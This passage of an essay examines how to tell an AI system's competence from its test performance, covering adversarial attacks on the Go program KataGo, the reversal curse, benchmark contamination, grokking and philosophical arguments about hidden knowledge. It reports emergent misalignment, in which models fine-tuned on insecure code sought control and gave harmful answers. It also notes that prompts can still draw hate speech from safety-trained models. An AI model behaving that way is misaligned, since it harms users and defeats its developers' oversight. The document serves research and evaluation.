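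Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its data. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

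What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. A network given the last hundred positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while the reverse was true of a network given only the last two. In effect, the first network had learned Kepler's description of the orbit and the second had learned Newton's. The first made more accurate predictions, because a long record helps to average out errors, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the network with the less versatile idea.

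Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that a general-purpose network can come to encode force, but it does not show that the network can use Newton's law. They could read the force off the network's internal activity, but this does not establish that encoding force would help the network with a new task. All their simulated planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to work out how mass affects force.

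### Encircling a Go champion

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They beat it at ordinary Go, with the usual rules and board, so its losses can't be excused the way a defender might excuse the taxi networks, by saying that they were never meant to handle detours.

Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at better than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best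 human players. When KataGo searched through ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it had found a weakness in KataGo that human opponents had not. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

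KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions like these. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after further training against the improved program it won 47% of games at one of the strong settings, again by capturing a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the repairs more thoroughly. A new attacker won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024 that had practised on many such positions, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

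Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost all the attackers it had practised against, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as the defender won 81% of games against it at a lower search setting. They then built a Go program on a different type of network to test whether the original design was at fault, and ring attacks defeated that program too.

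The first defeat may be an unfair measure of KataGo's grasp of Go, because no human champion has to face an opponent who can replay millions of games against a frozen copy of his mind. Its failure to benefit from the repairs is better evidence. The successful attacks differ in ways that matter little to a person, and a player can easily explain to a beginner how to defend against all of them. The beginner learns something about rings in general, but the networks had learned to deal with particular rings, so each variation was close to a new problem for them. These tests don't show whether KataGo has since overcome this, because the newest network tested is from May 2024.

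### Facts that run one way

Language models can also fail a simpler test, which is to recall a fact in either direction. Someone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually say both who directed it and what she directed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on facts like this one about fictitious people. The training sentences always gave the name and the description in the same order. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that a model then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

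Berglund and colleagues found a similar problem with real people's names. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. Writers mention Tom Cruise's mother mostly when writing about Tom Cruise, so the fact probably appeared in the training data far more often with his name first.

A model that fails to reverse a fact may still have partly learned it. The models could do the reversal if the question included the original sentence. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* also found that they could often pick the right answer from a list, but only if the training sentences had put the name first. People have similar lapses. Someone may fail to recall an actor's name from a plot summary, then recognise the name at once. But an adult who has just learned who directed a film seldom fails completely when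 asked what that person directed.

How a network is trained greatly affects its ability to answer reversed questions about facts it has learned. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in a text. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on each text once forwards and once backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

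It is less clear that backward training makes the knowledge versatile. A model that has seen a fact in both directions could have stored it as two separate facts, one for each direction. A tester could check this by correcting the fact in one direction only and seeing whether the answer in the other direction also changes.

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the models tested were older, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models that write out their reasoning could get around the problem another way, by listing likely directors and checking each one's films, much as people run through the alphabet to find the letter before Q.

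### Conclusions from scattered examples

Other experiments gave more favourable results. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each held only a little evidence about a hidden fact. In one of five tasks, the examples gave distances between real cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, a model could state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, such as what country it was in. It did so without writing out any intermediate steps.

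This looks much more like one piece of knowledge with many uses. Once training had linked the code number to Paris, the model could use what it had already learned about Paris to answer questions about the numbered city. In another task, the researchers trained models on pairs of numbers in which a hidden rule turned the first number into the second. The models could then describe the rule and apply it backwards, the kind of step that fails in the reversal curse. In some cases they did better after this training than when the same examples were included in the question.

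The ability was uneven. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and smaller models were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a partial success with the later GPT-4o. The model learned from descriptions how several fictitious chatbots behave. When it then saw unlabeled sample replies, it could name at least one of the chatbots they came from.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models merely store sentences, but they are compatible with the reversal curse. Distances to many cities narrow the answer until Paris is the only city that fits them all. The sentences about Daphne Barrington, by contrast, all led from her name to her film, and nothing in the training required going from the film to her name. Training on random walks differs from training on shortest routes in the same way.

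### A lesson that spreads too far

Transfer is sometimes unwanted. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws, without pointing out the flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" because the models' behaviour departed from what their developers wanted in areas that the new training did not cover.

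Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models trained on insecure code also did not change if the training requests explained that the code was for teaching, which gave the person asking a good reason to want the flaws. The change seems to have depended on what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and not only on the code itself.

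Researchers still dispute why the effect spreads so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they have supported rival explanations with different models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare. The effect also varies with the content of the training. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

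In this case, a small adjustment in one area changed the models' answers in many others, so the training clearly altered more than a narrow skill, though not obviously a piece of knowledge. A person who becomes bitter after losing a job may also treat friends, strangers and shop assistants worse, but nobody would explain this by saying that he had learned a versatile fact. Broad transfer shows that behaviour in different areas has a common source. The tester still has to find out whether that source is information or something more like a mood or a habit.

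It also gives developers a practical reason to run versatility tests on behaviour they do not want. A developer who fine-tuned a model for programming and tested only its programming would have missed most of the damage.

### Unfamiliar games and the software around a model

Most of these tests measure whether a system can reuse what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns something new. The player receives no instructions and has to discover by trial and error how a small computer game works, including what counts as winning. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the designers wanted games that are easy for people and that nobody has seen before. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that finds a solution only after thousands of moves earns little credit.

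Scores have risen quickly. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, gave the lower score. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model has available at each step. A long game produces more material than a model can easily handle, so some of it has to be shortened or dropped.

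Astra scored 63% without OpenAI's software and nearly 100% with it. Which of these counts as Astra's score depends on what one is trying to measure, so one has to say what the system includes before crediting it with competence. The software could not have solved any games without the model, so it makes sense to credit the higher score to the combination.

The same question arises about people. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do things that she can't do in her head, and her clients have no reason to mind if she always has it at work. An examiner who wants to know whether she understands compound interest might take it away. Similarly, KataGo combines a network with a search program that looks ahead. It was harder to beat when it searched more, and few people would say that the network alone was playing Go.

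The standard harness is better for comparing models, because otherwise a company could improve its software and credit the gain to its model, though the harness may suit some models more than others. A buyer who will use the model and software together should test them together, and should check that OpenAI's software helps with her own long tasks as well as with these games. If it does, the combination has a competence that transfers; otherwise, the jump to 99.9% reflects something closer to a narrow skill at the test.

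The rapid rise raises a similar doubt about the models. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that earlier tests in the series became vulnerable once developers could train on a lot of similar material. Practice on similar games might teach a system to explore any unfamiliar situation, or just to expect the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like. Scores on more such games would not show which it had learned. A different kind of unfamiliar task, such as learning to use new office software, would be a better check.

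### When the answers are in the training data

A system can also appear to solve a new problem because its training data contained the answer. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions on a test and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A system that has memorised 30% of a test's answers and can solve half of the other problems scores 65%, the same as a system that has memorised none and can solve 65% of the problems. On new questions, the first system would score 50%, while the second would still score 65%. Researchers call this problem contamination, and it affects tests of versatility especially badly because those tests depend on the questions being new.

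SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a model has to write a fix for each that passes automated tests. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, and for a time it was a leading test of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it would stop using it. The problems come from public projects that many companies train on, so the original fixes may be in the training data too. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix for some problems.

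OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and judged that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that reject correct repairs. Some checks require details that are missing from the problem description. Faulty checks lower the scores of capable systems, while memorised answers raise scores, so the two errors can partly offset each other.

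Together they can also expose memorisation. If a check accepts only a repair with a detail that nobody could infer from the description, a programmer working from the description will usually fail it. A model that passes may have been lucky, or it may have seen the original repair. A very high score on a test with many such checks should therefore make a reader more suspicious. However, the audited problems were ones that a model had often failed, so their error rate is weak evidence about the other 362.

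OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the success rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company then audited that test too. Better programming, leaked answers or both could produce such a rise. Testing the same models on bugs that programmers found and fixed only after the models' training data was collected could help distinguish these causes. A model that has learned to program should do about as well on those bugs, provided they are no harder.

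## Performance-transcendence: knowledge beyond what is displayed

A model can score above its competence if it has memorised a test's answers, or below it if the test's checks are faulty. People who read the scores usually want to know about the competence itself. Performance-transcendence is the pair of claims that knowledge can be present without performance and that no finite record of performance determines exactly what is known. Someone can accept one claim without the other. A strict behaviourist, for example, might agree that a sleeping pianist knows her pieces but insist that a long enough finite record of her playing would determine exactly what she knows.

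### A speaker who loses all use of English

In 1980 Noam Chomsky imagined an English speaker with a brain injury. The parts of her brain responsible for language are undamaged, but she cannot speak English, understand it or even think in it. Later the effects of the injury fade and she has her English back, without any lessons or further exposure to the language. Chomsky thinks that she knew English all along. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, examines his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

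1. While the effects of the injury last, the patient has no ability to use English.
2. If knowing English were an ability to use it, she would not know English during that time.
3. She does know English during that time, since she later recovers it without relearning.
4. Knowing English is therefore not an ability to use it.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected step 1. He accepted that the patient still knows English, but thought we could also say that she still has the ability to speak it and temporarily cannot exercise it. Chomsky replied that Kenny had invented a new sense of "ability" and given it all the properties of knowledge. Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny, because people already distinguish between having an ability and being able to exercise it when they talk about sleep. A footballer cannot play while he is asleep, but he does not lose his ability to play every night and regain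 it every morning.

Kenny also distinguished an ability from its vehicle, the physical structure that makes the ability possible. Alcohol, for example, is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, and a chemist can weigh the alcohol but not the power. In Kenny's terms, Chomsky confuses the patient's knowledge with its vehicle when he points to her undamaged brain structures.

Kenny seems right about abilities, but his reply concedes the claim that matters here, that knowledge can be present without performance. If the patient keeps an ability that she cannot exercise in any way, this claim holds even if knowledge is an ability. Although Kenny and Chomsky disagree about what knowledge is, they both hold that the patient's knowledge survived the injury.

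Tsohatzidis raises a second case against Chomsky. A child of English-speaking parents suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth. It prevents all use of language, even in thought, and the child dies at ten. A post-mortem finds that the language centres of his brain are as well developed as anyone's. Tsohatzidis thinks it obvious that the child never knew English, and that Chomsky could not say so if knowledge of a language consists only in such structures. But the story does not say what would have happened if the damage had healed on the child's tenth birthday, and the verdict depends on this. If he would have needed years of listening to English, like any infant, he had only the equipment for learning it. If he would have started speaking English the same day, it is much less obvious that he did not know it, though it is hard to see how he could have acquired English rather than Japanese.

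### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which rats learned a maze but didn't show it until they had a motive. They ran hungry rats through the maze once a day and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and improved only a little. A third group found nothing for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. On the eleventh day this group found food at the end, and the next day its errors dropped to about the level of the group that had found food from the start.

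The third group became as accurate as the first after only one rewarded run, while the first group had needed many. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering, and that the food gave them a reason to use what they had learned. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The comparison groups make this conclusion much stronger. The group that never found food lets us rule out the extra day in the maze as the cause of the sudden improvement, and the group that always found food shows how much a rat usually learns from a single rewarded run. Critics have pointed out that the unfed rats may have had small rewards of another kind, such as being let out of the maze. That matters to the question of whether animals can learn without any reward, but the rats had still learned more than their running showed.

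Adams and Dickinson's rats, described earlier, pressed a lever less once they disliked what it delivered. Here too, a change in what the animals wanted revealed learning that training sessions alone could not show. To find out what a poor performer has learned, we therefore have to ask whether it had any reason to perform. That question has to be asked differently for a language model, which may have no wants.

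### What a model would do if it "tried"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with the example of a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one vase right by luck, or wrong because the light is poor. Even a long run of successes may mislead, because he may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones all happen to be forgeries.

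To deal with such cases, they adapt an old philosophical analysis on which a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. Their version for models is this:

A model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across a suitable range of questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the clause about explanation, and does not imply that the model wants or intends anything. They propose a two-part behavioural test for trying. The output should change when someone alters the question in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration does not matter.

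Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the user had first told the model to answer 57 to every question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24. Repeating a number explains that output better than adding does, so the output is no evidence that the model can add. A model can also try to add and do it badly, as when its answers are always one too low but change with the numbers and not with the wording.

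The analysis helps explain why a model's scores depend so much on how a question is put. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples placed before a question often get the model to try the intended task rather than another. A request to reason step by step makes success more likely when the model is already trying. Training on human ratings, which developers use to make chatbots less harmful, mostly makes a model less likely to try certain tasks. After such training a model rarely tries to write hate speech, but the right prompt can still get it to do so, which suggests that the ability remains. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would likewise mask an ability without removing it, since the model could still produce the forbidden text even though the model and filter together could not.

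One weakness of the analysis is that testers discard all outputs on which the model did not try. If a model tries on 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 48 right, its success rate when it tries is 96%, although it answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. If it tries only on easy questions, the 96% is weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Testers could also publish the share of questions on which the model tried alongside its success rate.

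A model that never tries raises a harder problem. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still succeed if it tried. Philosophers met the same difficulty with a dancer so nervous that she flails whenever she tries to dance. One solution is to say that she can dance only if some other action available to her in practice, such as swaying to the music, would lead to her dancing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it.

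On this repaired analysis, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability, as most people would want. But the analysis gives the wrong result for Chomsky's patient, who seems to know English even though no action available to her would lead her to speak it. It fails here because it captures what a system can do in its current state, and the patient's knowledge shows only when her state changes.

### Whether training reveals a capacity or creates it

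Testers often fine-tune a model. If it then succeeds at a task it used to fail, the extra training may have brought out a capacity that was already there, or it may have created one. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model, since there is no difference in kind between adjusting an old network and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. But they accept that fine-tuning can be indirect evidence about the original model. If the fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, the ability was probably there already.

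In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in a similar way, by how much time he saved when he relearned a list that he could no longer recite. A tester could compare two models:

savings = 1 − (examples this model needs ÷ examples needed by a model known to lack the capacity)

If one model needs 200 examples to reach a certain score and the comparison model needs 20,000, the savings are 0.99. Chomsky's patient needs no lessons, so her savings are 1.

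High savings do not prove that the capacity was there before. Someone who could not open a safe can become able to open it after hearing a single sentence that gives the combination. We should therefore ask what information the examples contain. Fifty sentences of French cannot teach a model thousands of French words, so if it writes fluent French about many subjects afterwards, it must have had most of the vocabulary beforehand.

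Even then, the model may have started with something else that makes the new task easy to learn. A Spanish speaker learns Italian far faster than a Japanese speaker does, but few people would say she knew Italian before her first lesson. Fast learning shows that much of what the task requires was already in place. How much must be in place before a tester may say that the model "already could" do the task is partly a question of how to use the words, and reporting the examples used and the savings would be more informative than arguing over the label.

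### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare human and machine minds often mistake a difference in performance for a difference in competence. An image classifier may label a meaningless pattern of yellow and black stripes "school bus", an error people seem unlikely to make. But the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say the picture shows stripes. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people such images with a limited choice of labels, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so some of the apparent gap came from the difference in which answers were allowed.

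People have limits that many machines lack. For example, they see sharply only at the centre of their visual field, so an error that only a machine makes may sometimes reflect detail that people cannot see. Firestone proposes giving people and machines similar limits where possible, and otherwise adapting the task to each. Psychologists who compare species do something similar when they give an ape a task that does not require understanding spoken instructions.

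Harding and Sharadin apply the argument to comparisons between models. Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hinder another. They recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is really trying the task. Percy Liang and colleagues, who built a widely used set of tests, kept the prompts the same because they regard prompting as part of what users do. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the right choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A researcher interested in competence needs the best prompt for each model and should spend equal effort finding each one. Otherwise, a company that spends a month on its own model's prompt and an afternoon on a rival's will find more competence in its own model.

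### A machine that looks up every reply

Performance can show too little of what someone knows, but even flawless performance can leave open what produced it. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block describes a hypothetical look-up machine designed to pass for a person in a typed conversation of fixed length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can discuss chess, grief or the weather, but its programmers thought of every sensible thing it says. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, although it may converse as well as a clever person.

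Nobody could build Block's machine. If five different words could sensibly come next at every point, there would be 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, conversations of a hundred words, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Some philosophers think this weakens the example, since any machine small enough to exist would need a more compact method and might then deserve some credit for intelligence. But Block needed only the possibility of a machine with the full table to show that intelligence does not consist in behaviour alone. Complete tables are easy to build for small tasks. A table of every sum of two whole numbers below 113 has 12,769 entries and fits on any phone.

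Saul Kripke raised a related problem in 1982. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but also an invented rule, "quaddition", which gives the same results for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for anything else. An answer of 125 to 68 + 57 would rule out quaddition, but other rules match addition on every sum she has done so far and differ from it later. Kripke's problem arises because the record of her answers is always finite. Block's machine would remain a problem even if a judge could try every conversation of the permitted length, because the machine and the clever person would both do well in all of them.

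The philosopher Michael Devitt holds that linguists study the sentences speakers produce rather than the competence behind them, much as someone could study horseshoes without studying blacksmiths. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, replies that anyone can pick up a horseshoe, but only someone competent in a language can hear sentences in a stream of sound. In "John seemed to think Peter promised to leave", listeners understand that Peter is the one who would leave, though no sound before "to leave" marks him as its subject. Smith's point is a good one, because even a list of what speakers said depends on how listeners understand it. But it does not establish what form the speakers' knowledge takes, and Devitt could accept that listeners need competence while denying that this competence consists in knowledge about the language.

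### One cause behind many answers

If behaviour cannot distinguish Block's machine from a person who understands, the difference must lie in how they produce their replies. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test that develops Evans's contrast between a speaker who learned whole sentences and one who learned words. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this test to language models.

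Davies distinguished three ways a system can relate to a rule. It may merely conform to the rule, as Block's machine conforms to the rules of English. It may contain an explicit statement of the rule and consult it, as some older computer programs do. Or it may have what Davies called tacit knowledge, an intermediate case in which the system contains no statement of the rule, but one inner state or mechanism is the common cause of all the performances the rule covers.

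Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions in Paris and Berlin. It answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A network that had memorised each sentence would have a separate process for each answer. If the same inner part is instead at work whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, those answers have a common cause. An experimenter can test for this by changing that part, which should change all the answers about the tower together. In a network that had memorised the sentences, changing one process should affect only one answer.

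This also answers an objection that W. V. Quine made to Chomsky. Many sets of rules fit the same speech equally well, and Quine asked what could make one set the speaker's own if she cannot state any of them. On Davies's account, the rules that guide her are the ones whose pattern matches the causes of her speech, so two grammars that predict the same sentences may predict different effects of an injury.

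Davies denied that neural networks could pass this test. A common cause has to be triggered by something the cases share, and he thought that networks lack this because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is not quite the same as in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough for the same process to handle them.

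Budding's main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first traced which parts of a language model mattered most when it recalled a fact. They then altered weights in one such part so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new answer to the targeted sentence and usually to paraphrases of it, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding calls this preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, which Evans and Stich had doubts about.

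The results fit a shared cause better than a list of memorised sentences, but they don't show that the edited part was that cause, a gap Budding also discusses. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in places other than where the tracing had located the fact. An edit can therefore control many answers without changing whatever used to produce them. To show that a part was the common cause before the edit, an experimenter would also want to disable it and see whether exactly the answers that depend on the fact disappear.

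Davies's test also depends on which answers someone groups together. A part of a model may control every paraphrase of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but have no effect when someone asks which famous towers are in Paris, as the earlier experiments on reversed facts suggest. The model would then have tacit knowledge of the tower's location for one family of questions and might lack it for the other, a difference we miss if we say only that it "knows where the Eiffel Tower is."

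### Two ways to do sums

Arithmetic suits this test because the rule is exact and people can list all the cases. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned addition on a circle, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 comes to 2. Their circle had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It learned the training sums quickly but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

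A table of the training sums could not have supplied the missing 70%, so the network had found something general. Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was from the weights and the internal activity:

1. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k* ÷ 113 and *k* is a whole number. This places the 113 numbers at equal distances round a circle.
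2. It combines the two numbers by standard identities, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). In effect, it adds the angles.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k* and adds up the scores.

One value of *k* would leave some wrong answers almost level with the right one. For 100 + 50, the formula gives the following scores to the right answer, 37, and a wrong one, 45, if all five values count equally:

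| Value of *k* | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The two answers nearly tie on the first value alone (the exact score for 45 is about 0.998), but the right answer is far ahead over all five values.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies, about 95% of the total, improved its performance slightly. This is close to what Davies asked for, a small set of shared components behind every sum the rule covers.

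The experiment also bears on whether knowledge can be present without performance. The general method took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's test results stayed poor because it still relied partly on memorised sums, which didn't help with new ones. Nanda and colleagues found that if they kept only the five frequencies, the network's errors on the sums began to shrink before its ordinary test results improved. Like Tolman and Honzik's rats, the network had learned something its performance did not yet show. Its accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised material. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes two kinds of competing mechanism in the trained network, one that memorises and one that generalises.

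Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and swapped in internal activity from other problems to see which parts of the model affected the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance, and in the later layers about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's units, were enough.

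Most of these units responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One, for example, became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. No single unit could determine that 226 − 68 is 158, but the small effects of many units together made 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to such rules of thumb and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

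By Davies's test, a unit for results between 150 and 180 is a common cause of many answers, so the models have more structure than Block's machine. But each of these causes corresponds to a range or a pattern, and none corresponds to subtraction as a whole. The models therefore seem to have tacit knowledge of many partial regularities about sums, but not of the rule that explains them. A person could also get many sums right by knowing only a few hundred facts such as that two odd numbers add up to an even number.

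### What later work has found

Later studies complicate both halves of this contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changes in training settings had led other small networks to learn modular addition by qualitatively different mechanisms. So networks that answer equally well can differ internally, as one would expect from Block's argument. The paper also argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these differences. If so, whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

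*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on multiplication on the same kind of circle use a simple general rule that earlier analysts missed. The networks had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. The paper attributes the apparent messiness to the analysts' mathematical tools, which suited addition. Analysis with tools suited to multiplication shows that the network turns each number into a power of some fixed number and adds the exponents. On a circle of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which comes to 5.

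The same could be true of the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of heuristic from patterns that people could recognise, and counted a unit as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. A unit that plays a small part in a general method might be mistaken for a rule of thumb. They knew of earlier evidence that language models use wave-like representations in addition, but took these to be one part of a more complex mechanism. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them by something close to the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues had studied two of these models.

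The dispute is about fairly small models from 2021 to 2024, and neither account settles how the leading models of late 2026 add, regardless of those models' descriptions of their own methods. But the dispute does give a reason to trust a positive result on Davies's test more than a negative one. If an experimenter finds a common cause and shows that removing it ruins the right answers, that is good evidence that the cause exists. Finding only a jumble is weaker evidence that there is no common cause, because the experimenter may have used the wrong mathematics to look for one.

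### Whether anyone can test a hidden competence

Critics of performance-transcendence object that a competence that never has to be displayed cannot be tested. If a rat's failure to do calculus could always be explained by a lack of motivation, anyone could attribute any knowledge to anything and never be proved wrong.

A claim about hidden competence does, however, predict what will happen when an obstacle goes away. Chomsky's patient should speak English as soon as her injury heals, without lessons. Tolman and Honzik's rats should run well soon after they find food, and a network with a general method for sums should do better on new ones once researchers remove what it has memorised. Any of these predictions could turn out false. If the patient had needed to relearn English from the beginning, that would have been strong evidence that the injury had destroyed her knowledge of it.

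The reply works only if whoever claims a hidden competence names the obstacle before seeing the result. Otherwise they can blame each failure on another obstacle that nobody has yet removed. Removing the obstacle must also not supply the missing knowledge, which is why it matters that the patient recovers without hearing English. A comparison with a subject that lacks the competence helps show that removing the obstacle would not have been enough by itself. The claim about the rat and calculus fails the first requirement, because nobody can name an obstacle whose removal would enable a rat to differentiate a function.

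Some obstacles never go away. If the patient dies before she recovers, doctors could still learn something about her from patients with the same injury who did recover. People likewise know that a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because they have seen similar glasses break. This evidence is indirect and depends on how alike the cases are. The comparison is weaker for the child who never used language, because the child has no earlier life as a speaker.

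Showing that a model lacks a competence is harder than showing that it has one. One success after removing an obstacle can be good evidence that the model already had the capacity, but a failure shows only that removing that obstacle was not enough. A developer who claims that a model cannot write an effective phishing email should therefore say which prompts the testers tried, how much they fine-tuned the model and whether any safeguards were still on.

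## Giving reasons and having them

Examiners rarely accept a right answer without an explanation, because they assume that anyone who knows an answer has reasons for it and can give them. Rational justification, the last of the three proposed marks of knowledge, requires only that the person have reasons. People easily confuse having reasons with being able to give them, because "having reasons" can mean several different things.

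### Four questions about one diagnosis

Ruth, a hospital doctor, examines a man who is short of breath and concludes that he has a blood clot in his lung. She is right. A colleague might ask four questions about her reasons:

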